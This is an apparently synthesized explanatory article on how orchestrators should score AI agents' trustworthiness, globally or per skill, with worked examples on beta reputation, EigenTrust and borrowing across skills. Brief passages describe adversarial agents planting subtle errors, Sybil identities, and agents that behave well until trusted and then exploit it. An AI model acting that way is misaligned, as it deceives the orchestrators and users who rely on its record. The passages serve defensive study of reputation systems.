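# When trust between AI agents should depend on demonstrated skill

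## What it means to trust an agent for a particular skill

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking its own steps, such as writing code, operating other software or sending messages. An agent swarm is a group of many such agents that pass tasks and answers to one another. The agents often run on different models, use different tools and belong to different owners, so they differ in what they do well. An orchestrator, which may be a fixed program or another agent, decides which agent gets each task, or whose answer counts when several have answered.

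The orchestrator cannot directly observe how good an agent is, so it has to judge from what the agent has done before. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, distinguish an agent's competence from its record. Competence in a skill is the agent's true but unobserved success rate on tasks of that kind. The record is the number of observed attempts and successes for each skill. A skill is any kind of task that the system's designer chooses to count separately. Xia and Wang classify tasks by the app they mainly involve, so a task involving two apps is counted under only one of them.

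Here, trust means one party's willingness to rely on another, and reputation means a shared record, open to everyone who might want to rely on the agent. A person may trust someone with a bad reputation because of private experience. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, also distinguishes two kinds of trust, using the example of a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. Most people would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, although their estimate of the chance that it holds has not changed. Jøsang calls the estimate reliability trust and the choice to depend on the rope decision trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should hand work to one another, distinguishes reputation from trust in a similar way. It defines reputation as the public history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a threshold that each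 delegator sets privately for the task. An agent with a good reputation may still fall short of the threshold when the stakes are high.

An agent's record is only as reliable as the observations in it. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) treats first-hand experience as the most reliable evidence about an agent. But in a large system, most pairs of agents have rarely interacted, so they rely on reports from third parties, who may have unusual preferences or be colluding. Xia and Wang avoid this problem by considering only tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether a payment went through. This restriction excludes summaries and translations. Even when a check shows that an agent failed, it doesn't show whether the agent was unable or unwilling to do the task. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models a user deciding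 whether to delegate, therefore treats reputation as a belief about ability and honesty together.

### Trust to do something

Researchers who study trust between programs widely accept that trust depends on who trusts, whom they trust, and what they trust them to do. Good intentions do not make up for lacking the skill a task requires. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who trusts a mechanic with the car but would not let the same mechanic perform heart surgery.

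Stephen Marsh gave the idea an early computational form in a doctoral thesis of 1994. Marsh distinguished an agent's basic disposition to trust anyone, its general trust in one particular agent, and its situational trust, which is trust in that agent in one particular situation. Trust values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the matter at all, and on Marsh's view trust requires consideration. For agent $x$ deciding whether to cooperate with agent $y$ in situation $\alpha$, the formula is

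$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \hat{T}_x(y).$$

Here $U$ is how useful the situation is to $x$, $I$ is how important it is to $x$, and $\hat{T}_x(y)$ is $x$'s estimate of general trust in $y$, based on their past dealings. If usefulness is 0.8, importance is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6, situational trust is 0.24. $x$ cooperates if that exceeds a threshold it calculates separately.

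The formula multiplies usefulness and importance, which describe what $x$ stands to gain, by a last factor, which describes $y$. The same mechanic, with the same skill, therefore gets less situational trust for a trivial repair than for an important one. The last factor depends on the kind of task because Marsh has $x$ consult past dealings in similar or identical situations. Skill-conditional trust, the subject of Xia and Wang's study, keeps only this last factor. They write it $R(i \mid k)$, the trust to place in agent $i$ for a task that needs skill $k$, and its ideal value is the agent's competence in that skill. The orchestrator can decide afterwards what the task is worth and how much risk to accept.

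Some recent designs for agent systems take the same position. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for distributed agents, rejects a universal trust score and has the system evaluate trust separately for each purpose. It lists inputs for this evaluation, including verified identity, past reliability and current context, but the list has no rule for the harder problem of weighing them against one another.

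### Three agents and three skills

A small invented example will serve throughout. Three agents have each attempted tasks in coding, payments and bill-splitting. Each entry gives successes over attempts.

| Agent | Coding | Payments | Bill-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45/50 | 4/10 | 0/1 |
| B | 10/20 | 18/20 | 1/2 |
| C | 14/20 | 14/20 | 2/2 |

A looks like the agent to use for coding and B the agent to use for payments. Real agents can differ in the same way. On AppWorld, a public benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, Xia and Wang found that, of 14 agents, one was best at phone tasks, another at payments through Venmo, and a third at Spotify. Those agents ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so which ones won no longer matters much.

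The bill-splitting column is hard to interpret because it records so few attempts. C succeeded in both of its attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 70% would do the same about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and one with a rate of 50% would do so a quarter of the time. A's single failure is even weaker evidence, since an agent with a 90% success rate still fails one attempt in ten. A's 45 successes out of 50 in coding are much stronger evidence, because an agent with a true rate of 70% would match or beat that score less than once in a thousand such runs.

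Payments and bill-splitting are related skills. Xia and Wang illustrate this with two real apps, Venmo for paying people and Splitwise for dividing a shared bill. B's 18 successes in payments are therefore probably some evidence of how well B splits bills. Using them this way is borrowing. An orchestrator that never borrows can infer very little about bill-splitting and nothing about a fourth skill that no agent has tried. Cerutti and colleagues also point out this weakness of separate ratings.

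### Sending the task to one agent

An orchestrator can use trust values to route: it sends each task to the agent with the highest value. Yu describes this as the consensus rule among researchers on trust between agents, with the value taken for the type of task in question. To measure how well a router does, Xia and Wang use routing regret, the true competence lost by choosing the agent that was chosen and not the best one, averaged over skills:

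$$\text{Regret} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max_i \theta_{i,k} - \theta_{a_k,k}\right).$$

$K$ is the number of skills, $\theta_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s competence in skill $k$, and $a_k$ is the agent that the router picks for that skill. The router picks agents using estimates of their competence, but regret depends on their true competence. Computing regret therefore requires knowing the true values, which is simplest in a simulation, where the experimenter sets them in advance.

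Suppose the observed success rates in coding and payments are the true rates, and the true rates in bill-splitting are 0.40 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.70 for C. An orchestrator that pools all tasks sends everything to A, which has the highest overall success rate, with 49 successes in 61 attempts. Compared with choosing the best agent for each skill, it loses nothing on coding, 0.50 on payments and 0.45 on bill-splitting, for an average regret of 0.32. An orchestrator that uses the separate record for each skill picks A for coding and B for payments, but it picks C for bill-splitting because C succeeded in both of its attempts. It loses 0.15 on bill-splitting and nothing on the other two skills, for an average regret of 0.05.

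The average gives every skill the same weight, however often tasks of that kind arrive. By the formula, B is a much better sole choice than A, with a regret of 0.13. But if 80% of incoming tasks are coding, 15% payments and 5% bill-splitting, sending everything to A loses about 0.10 per task, while sending everything to B loses 0.32. A low regret therefore doesn't guarantee good results on the tasks a given swarm actually receives. The formula also ignores how serious a failure is, so a botched payment counts the same as a botched line of code.

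It also assumes that an agent remains equally competent as its workload grows. Yu's main objection to always picking the most reputable agent is that every other party picks it too. If that agent can handle only a limited number of tasks at once, it falls behind, and the delays damage its reputation.

### Weighing several answers

Instead of picking one agent, the orchestrator may put a question to several and combine their answers. For yes-or-no questions there is an exact result, which Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, established for human committees whose members differ in ability. If each voter is right with known probability $p$, the voters err independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, then the best rule is a weighted vote in which each voter's weight is

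$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. That outweighs five voters who are each right 60% of the time, since they get 0.41 each and 2.03 together.

Suppose the strong voter, who is right 90% of the time, answers yes, and the five weak voters, who are each right 60% of the time, answer no. If the truth is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.0092. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.0078. Yes is therefore slightly more likely, with a 54% chance of being correct, but a sixth weak voter answering no would reverse the result. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, which is where the weights come from. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), a paper on learning whom to follow in collective decisions, gives another proof of the same rule by pairing each pattern of right and wrong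 voters with its opposite.

The weights make the choice between one trust value and several quite consequential. Treat the success rates in the table as rates of correct answers to yes-or-no questions, and suppose that B answers yes to a question about payments while A and C answer no. With one overall rate per agent, A and C have a combined weight of 2.32 against B's 0.80, and the answer is no. With the rates for payments alone, B has 2.20, C has 0.85, and A, which is wrong more often than right, has −0.41. The answer becomes yes. (A negative weight makes sense here because there are only two answers, so a voter who is usually wrong points to the right one. On a task with many ways to fail, a 40% success rate carries no such message.)

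Real orchestrators do not know $p$, and estimating it from the raw record can go badly wrong. C's two out of two in bill-splitting gives an estimated $p$ of 1 and an infinite weight, so C's vote would settle every question about splitting a bill. A's zero out of one gives a weight of minus infinity. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a cautious substitute for short records, the estimated rate minus one half, which stays finite. However, it cannot exploit one outstanding voter as the exact rule does. In the example of the six voters, the strong one would get 0.4 and the five weak ones 0.5 between them, so the weak ones would outvote the strong one and reverse the exact rule's decision. Berend and Kontorovich also study a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior, an initial estimate worth a stated number of imaginary tasks. Adding one imaginary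 success and one imaginary failure to C's record turns two out of two into three out of four and gives a weight of 1.10.

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption of the original result, and in a swarm it will often fail. Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where five weak voters always err together, their votes provide only as much evidence as one vote, so their combined weight should be 0.41, not 2.03.

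The five may also share a single owner with an interest in the outcome. In a Sybil attack, described in Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), one party presents many false identities as separate participants. In whitewashing, a participant drops an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* traces this to the ease of getting a new identity online.

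Designers disagree about how an orchestrator should turn records like those in the table into trust. Some would give each agent a single global score for every kind of task, which makes the most of scarce evidence. Others would keep a separate score for each skill, but disagree about whether a nearly empty entry, such as A's in bill-splitting, should be used alone or supplemented with A's record in payments. Still others think the past is a poor guide, and would have the orchestrator check each result as it comes in or require the agent to stake something that it loses if the work is bad.

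## The case for one score per agent

Defenders of a global score start from how thin the evidence usually is. ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, includes a registry for feedback on them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of that registry, counted 122,798 feedback records for 28,592 rated agents on Base, the busiest of the three blockchains it covered. That is about four records per agent. Dividing four records among three skills leaves almost nothing in each, whereas pooling them gives at least a rough idea of the agent. (The records may also be less independent than they look: on another of the blockchains, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444.)

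With a global score, the designer also doesn't have to decide what counts as a skill. A task that involves two apps affects the same score as any other task. When no agent has tried a certain kind of task, the orchestrator still has a crude ranking to go by.

One number is also easy to publish and compare. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) grades recorded runs of an agent on ten points, including planning and security, and merges the grades into one Composite Trust Score because ten numbers are hard to compare across many agents. The grades cover stages of a task, not kinds of task, but they show how merging can hide a weakness. Security counts for 8% of the total, so an agent with 0 on security and 100 on everything else would average 92. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 if security, or either of two other grades, falls below 30. The cap doesn't cover the remaining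 seven, so an agent that cannot plan at all could still get 90. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (2020) that a score alone gives users no way to judge whether it reflects their current needs.

### Counting successes: the beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn a record into a score with a formula from elementary statistics. For an agent with $s$ successes in $n$ attempts,

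$$\text{score} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the same prior as before, one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with no record gets 0.5, and an agent with seven successes and one failure gets 8/10, or 0.8, slightly below its raw rate of 0.875. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the record. The score is the mean of that distribution.

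Combining evidence from several sources only takes addition. If one user reports seven successes and one failure, and another reports three successes and one failure, the agent has ten successes in twelve attempts and a score of 11/14, or 0.79. Jøsang and Ismail designed the system for online trade, so they also let a report count for less when it comes from someone with a poor reputation, and for more when the transaction was valuable.

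Old evidence can mislead, for instance after an owner has changed the model behind an agent. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply all earlier evidence by a forgetting factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, each time a new result comes in. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a result from ten tasks ago counts for about a third of a new one. The whole record then never counts for more than ten new results, and even an agent that never fails cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92. Forgetting therefore loses some of the evidence gained by pooling. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has language models negotiate repeatedly and update trust with a running average, which reduces the weight of old evidence in the same way.

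The beta curve also shows how certain a score is. TRAVOS, a later system that Nunes and colleagues describe, measures this certainty as the share of the curve that lies within a chosen distance of the score. In the example, agent A's single failure in bill-splitting gives a score of 0.33, with only 27% of the curve within 0.1 of it. A's whole record of 61 tasks gives a score of 0.79, with about 95% of the curve within 0.1 of it. Pooling makes the orchestrator far more certain, but only about A's average over the tasks A happened to get. Xia and Wang describe the same trade-off in statistical terms, saying that a global score has low variance, because a few lucky results barely move it, but is biased when agents specialise.

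### Weighing the raters: EigenTrust

Adding up reports works badly if many of the reporters lie. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses this problem in file-sharing networks, where some peers (the computers in the network) handed out fake files and vouched for one another. The algorithm weights each peer's ratings by that peer's own trust score, which is itself calculated from other peers' ratings. It therefore repeats the calculation until the scores stabilize.

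Each peer $i$ first subtracts its bad downloads from peer $j$ from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the total over all the peers it has rated, which gives $c_{ij}$. A peer's ratings therefore always sum to 1, and nobody gains influence by handing out enormous scores. The network then updates every peer's trust value $t_j$ in rounds:

$$t_j^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i^{(k)} + a\,p_j.$$

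The sum adds up the ratings given to peer $j$, each weighted by the rater's current trust. The last term gives a fixed share $a$ of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the founders of the network, and $p_j$ is peer $j$'s portion of that share. Without this term, a group whose members rated only one another would keep all the trust that reached them. The rounds stop when the values no longer change noticeably, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

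Suppose there are three peers, only peer 1 is pre-trusted, and $a$ is 0.2. Peer 1 has had seven good downloads and one bad one from peer 2, and three good and one bad from peer 3. Good minus bad is 6 for peer 2 and 2 for peer 3, so peer 1 rates them 0.75 and 0.25. Peer 2 has had five good downloads from each of the others, and peer 3 has had one from each, so both rate the other two peers equally, at 0.5 each.

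| | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After round 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After round 2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Final values | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Peer 2 ranks above peer 3 only because peer 1 rates it higher, since peers 2 and 3 each rate the other two equally. Peer 1 ranks first only because it is pre-trusted. If $a$ were zero, the scores would be 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28, and peer 2 would rank first. In a network this small, the choice of whom to trust in advance can decide the ranking. But in Kamvar and colleagues' larger simulations, pre-trusted peers scored above average but rarely came first.

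EigenTrust did well against crude attacks. With 40% of the peers malicious and vouching for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake when users picked sources at random, and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Much of that 10% came from honest users' mistakes. Attackers did better when they divided the work. Some malicious peers served only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others that served fakes. Together they achieved 5,000 fake downloads by providing about 400 good uploads, whereas malicious peers that each mixed good and fake files needed more than 1,000. Kamvar and colleagues had assumed that peers who are honest about files will also be honest in their ratings, so EigenTrust already carries trust over from one activity to another.

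Several designs for language models reuse the idea. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate one another's solutions, and ratings from agents with a high reputation count for more. *EigenBench* (2025) applies the EigenTrust calculation to language models' judgments of one another and converts the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, to make them easier to read. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a global ranking for a future web of agents. The agents' callers report results separately for each type of task, which could support skill-conditional trust, but the ranking algorithm adds the types together.

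An orchestrator that can check outcomes itself doesn't need any of this. Xia and Wang observe that a verified result is worth the same whoever passes it on, so the orchestrator only has to count verified results. EigenTrust values are also shares of a fixed total, not success rates. Peer 1's value of 0.43 doesn't mean it succeeds 43% of the time, and all three peers could be mediocre. An orchestrator therefore can't use such a value as the probability $p$ in the rule for weighted votes.

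### Credibility scores for teams of language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each language-model agent one credibility score, which starts at 0.5. The agents answer a question, usually after exchanging messages, and a coordinator combines their answers with the scores in view. The team then receives a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 for the quality of the final answer, and each agent's score changes according to its contribution:

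$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} \times (1 + \eta \times \text{contribution} \times r).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast scores move. If it is 0.2, an agent with a score of 0.50 that contributed 0.5 to the answer rises to 0.55 if the answer is perfect and drops to 0.45 if it is worthless. An honest agent that the team ignored contributed little to the failure, so it loses little.

When the agents work alone, each one's contribution can be measured by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the reward from adding the agent's answer to each possible subset of the others' answers. When the agents talk to each other, removing one could change what the rest say, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use another language model to assess each agent's contribution from the conversation.

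Each test team had five agents, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised one team's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. Accuracy also rose in nearly every other combination of model, team layout and benchmark, but it fell by 7 points in one.

Those gains are relative to the same coordinator without the scores. Majority voting did better than credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the voters were adversaries. Some of the adversaries had switched to the right answer during the discussion, and the judge often misjudged contributions to long calculations. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy with credibility scores stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversaries. The coordinator without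 scores never exceeded 24%. Neither result is impressive, since guessing among four options gets 25%. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Replacing it with a 3-billion-parameter model cut the best GSM8K result by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if the system needs a much stronger judge, it may be better to have the judge do the task.

All five agents in a team ran on the same model, so the main difference between them was whether they had instructions to mislead. That trait stays the same from one question to the next, and one score per agent can capture it. The experiment provides much less evidence about honest agents with different specialities.

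A global score can fail even against dishonest agents, because an agent can behave well until its score is high and then exploit it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included this attack in its tests of the beta system, EigenTrust and five other ways of combining answers in debates between language models. On competition mathematics, none of the seven averaged above 54.4% accuracy under attack. The paper's own system reached 62.0% by also examining each current answer and limiting the combined weight of agents that run on the same model.

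### What the global score does with A, B and C

In the running example, A succeeded in 49 of 61 attempts (0.80), C in 30 of 42 (0.71), and B in 29 of 42 (0.69). The beta formula lowers each score by about 0.01 but doesn't change their order, so A still gets every task, including payments, where it succeeds only 40% of the time.

A's lead also depends on which tasks it got. Coding, its best skill, makes up 50 of its 61 tasks, but only 20 of the 42 tasks that B and C each attempted. The table below holds each agent's success rate in each skill fixed and changes only the mix of tasks.

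| Agent | Score with A's mix of tasks | Score with B's and C's mix |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.71 |

A would come last if it had the same mix of tasks as B and C. Its score of 0.80 is a good guide only for a swarm whose work is mostly coding.

New failures lower the score, but slowly. If A now receives only payment tasks and keeps succeeding at 40% of them, its overall rate falls below C's after about 18 payments, 11 of them failures. The orchestrator then switches to C for everything, including coding, although A is still the best coder.

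The crowding that Yu warned of appeared in a simulation by Kamvar and colleagues. When 20 honest peers always chose the most trusted source, one peer came to serve almost every request it could answer. It was a different peer in each run, so early luck probably determined which one. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to trust, and keeping a 10% chance of choosing a peer with no trust yet. In their simulations, this kept out fake files as well as always choosing the most trusted source did. The method suits A, B and C less well, because their scores are so close that each would be chosen almost equally often. Weighting the choice by their global scores would raise success in payments from 40% to 65%, but lower success in coding from 90% to 71%.

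One score per agent is enough if one agent is best at everything, since a router that picks that agent has no regret. It is also enough if agents differ only in general ability, because every skill then produces the same ranking. A strong correlation between skills does not guarantee this. Xia and Wang found a correlation of 0.79 between skills on AppWorld, but different agents still came first in different apps.

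An agent can be better than another at every skill and still have a lower global score. Suppose D succeeds in 19 of 20 coding tasks and 40 of 80 payments, while E succeeds in 72 of 80 coding tasks and 8 of 20 payments. D is better at coding (95% against 90%) and at payments (50% against 40%), but it scores 0.59 overall and E scores 0.80, because D took on most of the payments, which are harder. This is Simpson's paradox. An orchestrator can correct for it only by keeping separate results for each skill, which a global score avoids.

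## The case for a separate score for each skill

An orchestrator that keeps results apart by skill can see that D is better than E at both coding and payments. Researchers on trust between programs have proposed such records since at least 2001, when Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* described reputation as having many facets. Their example is an airline, whose overall reputation combines separate ones for its planes, luggage handling and food. In REGRET, an agent rates each aspect of a deal from −1 to 1 and averages the ratings for that aspect, giving recent ones more weight. It combines the aspects only when it needs an overall judgement, and each agent can choose its own weights. One buyer might judge sellers 60% on product quality, 20% on price and 20% on prompt delivery.

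Quality and delivery are aspects of a single deal, but the same bookkeeping works for different kinds of task, such as coding and payments. REGRET also gives each value a reliability, which has two parts. The first grows with the number of ratings, up to a number that the designer considers enough. If that number is ten, two ratings give 0.31 out of 1 and five give 0.71. The second measures how consistent the ratings are. C's two successes in bill-splitting would get the maximum for consistency, because the two ratings are identical. If an agent has no ratings of its own, REGRET uses the reputation of its group, which in a swarm could be the other agents that run on the same model.

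Recent proposals for AI agents take a similar approach. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that an agent could carry a portfolio of credentials, each covering one skill and digitally signed by its issuer. An orchestrator with a legal document to translate would search for agents with a credential in legal translation from an issuer it trusts. The proposal is partly meant to stop agents from inflating a general reputation by taking only easy tasks. An agent could no longer use easy tasks of other kinds to appear good at translation, but it could still choose easy translations. The orchestrator would also have to judge which issuers to trust.

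*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) separates skills most strictly. In its example, a marketplace needs an agent to audit the security of a program that handles $10 million. One candidate has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus 10 security audits that only automated scanners checked. A newer candidate has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, all reviewed by experts. A global score would probably favour the first. AgentReputation keeps a separate card for each kind of work. For this job it uses only the security cards and gives more weight to results that were checked more strictly, so it selects the newer agent.

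That seems the right choice, but the example is invented and Chishti and colleagues report no experiment. They also claim that performance in one domain gives no information about performance in another, which is stronger than their argument needs. The correlation of 0.79 between skills on AppWorld suggests that a record in one skill often gives some information about others. Thirty audits by themselves also leave a lot of uncertainty, since an observed rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%.

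Better evidence comes from human freelancers. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, analysed more than a million completed tasks on oDesk, where employers hired remote workers for many kinds of job. They assumed that each worker has a hidden quality in each category of work, and estimated it from the worker's ratings by category and the ratings of other workers with similar histories. Their predictions were up to 25% more accurate than baselines built on feedback scores. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis conclude that a market should show different scores for the same worker, depending on the job they are applying for.

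The 25% is a best case, and the models predicted employers' ratings, which are a less rigorous measure than a program's check. Kokkodis notes in *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems for Online Work* that such ratings tend to be too positive to tell workers apart. Splitting them by skill does not correct this. The models also filled gaps with evidence from similar workers, so their success supports estimating each skill separately more than it supports basing each estimate only on a worker's own record in that skill.

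### What separate records cost

In the running example, C leads bill-splitting with two successes in two attempts, although its true success rate is 0.70 and B's is 0.85. With two attempts each, an orchestrator that breaks ties at random would prefer C to B 38% of the time. Reducing that to below 5% would take about 40 attempts each on this skill alone. The AppWorld data contain 2,352 runs across 14 agents and seven apps, which is only 24 for each pairing of agent and app.

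The mistake also tends to last. Once C leads, it gets all the bill-splitting tasks, and its observed rate settles near 0.70. B gets no more tasks, so its rate stays at 0.50. C's rate has only an 8% chance of ever falling below B's. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record doesn't help, because it moves C's rate to 0.75 and leaves B's at 0.50.

Workers face the same problem when they change fields. *Atelier* (2016) describes a system of short paid internships for online freelancers, motivated by the fact that a reputation in one field doesn't transfer to another. Without ratings in the new field, a worker struggles to get the jobs that would produce them. Chishti and colleagues leave this problem open for AI agents, but suggest larger deposits, low-risk trial tasks or demonstrations as possible ways for an agent to get started.

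Defining skills more narrowly makes each record more relevant but also shorter. *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling* describes this tradeoff and concludes that a system should adapt, drawing fine distinctions only where they matter. An orchestrator could also keep the narrow skills and count evidence about one toward related ones.

### Borrowing from related skills

Borrowing has a forerunner in research on crowd work, in which many people do small tasks online. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (2016) mentions a method that links similar tasks in a graph and uses a worker's finished tasks to estimate how reliable that worker will be on open ones. Xia and Wang do something comparable for skills. They estimate agent $i$'s competence in skill $k$ as

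$$\hat{\tau}_{i,k} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} W_{k,\ell}\, s_{i,\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} W_{k,\ell}\, n_{i,\ell}}.$$

Here $n_{i,\ell}$ is the number of attempts the agent has made in skill $\ell$, and $s_{i,\ell}$ is how many succeeded. The sums run over all skills, including $k$. The coupling $W_{k,\ell}$ sets how much an attempt in skill $\ell$ counts towards skill $k$. An attempt in skill $k$ itself counts as 1. The estimate is therefore a success rate in which attempts in other skills count for less.

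Different choices of $W$ turn this formula into quite different methods. If every coupling between different skills is 0, each skill has its own separate record. If every coupling is 1, the result is a global score. In between, the designer can sort skills into blocks of related ones and use a fixed coupling strength $\beta$, from 0 to 1, within each block and 0 elsewhere. Xia and Wang's last version, which they call adaptive, sets each coupling from the data:

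$$W_{k,\ell} = \beta\,\max(R_{k,\ell},\,0).$$

$R_{k,\ell}$ is the correlation between success rates in skills $k$ and $\ell$ across all the agents. If it is zero or negative, results in one skill do not count toward the score for the other.

Suppose that payments and bill-splitting form one block and coding stands alone. B has one success in two attempts at bill-splitting and borrows from its record of 18 successes in 20 payments, so its estimate for bill-splitting is $(1+18\beta)/(2+20\beta)$. C's estimate is $(2+14\beta)/(2+20\beta)$. B's estimate exceeds C's when $\beta$ is greater than 0.25.

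| Estimate for bill-splitting | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | C |
| Fixed coupling, β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | C |
| Fixed coupling, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.75 | B |
| Adaptive coupling, β = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | B |
| Full pooling | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 | A |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, B's 20 payments act as a prior worth ten tasks with a 90% success rate. This prior is specific to B, so it can change how the agents rank, whereas adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every agent's record could not. Full pooling goes too far and picks A, the worst of the three at splitting bills. Xia and Wang use a $\beta$ of 0.1 throughout their tests, which would be too low to correct the choice here.

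Adaptive coupling gets the right answer in the table, but only by luck. Bill-splitting has a correlation of 0.60 with payments, while coding correlates negatively with both, so the orchestrator borrows only from payments. But the evidence on bill-splitting comes from just five attempts. If A's single attempt at bill-splitting had succeeded, the skill's correlation would have been −0.80 with payments and 0.87 with coding, and the orchestrator would have borrowed from coding and chosen A. Xia and Wang work with 12 or 14 agents, which makes the correlations more stable, but their formula for the correlation still weights a success rate from one attempt as heavily as a rate from fifty.

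Cerutti and colleagues are more cautious about carrying trust from one context to another. They represent trust as three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and use a second such set to represent confidence that the old record applies in the new context. In their example, a sensor usually fails after sandstorms, so an analyst should put little faith in a reading received just after one, however good the sensor's overall record is.

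They require any rule for combining the two sets to meet four conditions:

- Full confidence leaves the original trust unchanged.
- If the analyst is sure that the record doesn't hold in the new context, the result is complete disbelief.
- If the analyst has no idea whether it holds, the result is complete uncertainty.
- Belief never ends up higher than it was in the original context.

None of the eleven existing operations that Cerutti and colleagues checked meets all four requirements, so they construct a new one. They don't specify how to calculate the confidence in the first place, which Xia and Wang do using $\beta$ and the measured correlation. But Cerutti and colleagues' method tracks uncertainty, while Xia and Wang's estimator produces only a success rate. A borrowed 0.8 therefore looks the same as an earned 0.8, and a dishonest agent can exploit this.

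### How much to borrow

Suppose an agent's competence in bill-splitting is 0.8 and it has made four attempts. Its observed success rate is correct on average but varies a lot from one set of four attempts to the next, a kind of error statisticians call variance. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 / 4, or 0.04, so a typical error is 0.2.

Suppose the same agent has also made 40 payments, and its competence at payments differs from its competence at bill-splitting by 0.1. Its success rate at payments varies much less, with a variance of about 0.16 / 40, or 0.004. But as an estimate of its bill-splitting competence, that rate is off by 0.1 on average, however many payments the agent makes. This constant error, called bias, adds 0.1², or 0.01, which brings the mean squared error to about 0.014. That is roughly a third of the error from the agent's own four attempts at bill-splitting. The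 payments record is the better guide until the agent has made about 11 attempts at bill-splitting.

A mixture beats both. Giving 26% of the weight to the four attempts at bill-splitting and 74% to the payments lowers the expected squared error to about 0.010. In Xia and Wang's formula, that corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.29. More generally, if a single attempt has variance $v$ (0.16 here), the agent has $m$ attempts in the related skill, and its competence there differs by $d$, the error is smallest when

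$$\beta = \frac{v}{v + m d^2}.$$

The best $\beta$ doesn't depend on the number of attempts in the skill itself, but it falls as the number in the related skill grows. With a difference of 0.1, it is 0.62 for ten payments and 0.04 for 400. The borrowed attempts together should never count for more than $v/d^2$, or 16, attempts at bill-splitting, because extra payments reduce the variance but not the bias. A fixed $\beta$ sets no such limit. Even with a $\beta$ of 0.1, 400 payments count as 40 attempts and outweigh a short record in bill-splitting.

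An orchestrator doesn't know $d$, so it has to guess. The correlation between two skills is a poor substitute for $d$, because skills can be perfectly correlated even if every agent is much worse at one of them. Such a gap matters less for choosing an agent than for estimating its success rate. If everyone is 0.1 worse at bill-splitting than at payments, agents with a similar mix of attempts are all overrated at bill-splitting by the same amount, and their order doesn't change. But an agent that has mostly made payments is overrated more than one that has mostly split bills, and may rank above it without being better at bill-splitting.

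Xia and Wang relate their estimator to a result that James and Stein published in 1961. It concerns estimating three or more unknown averages from equally noisy, normally distributed observations. Pulling all the observations towards a value chosen in advance gives a smaller expected total squared error than taking each at face value, whatever the true averages are. The strength of the pull depends on the data, and it is slight when the observations lie far from the chosen value compared with the noise.

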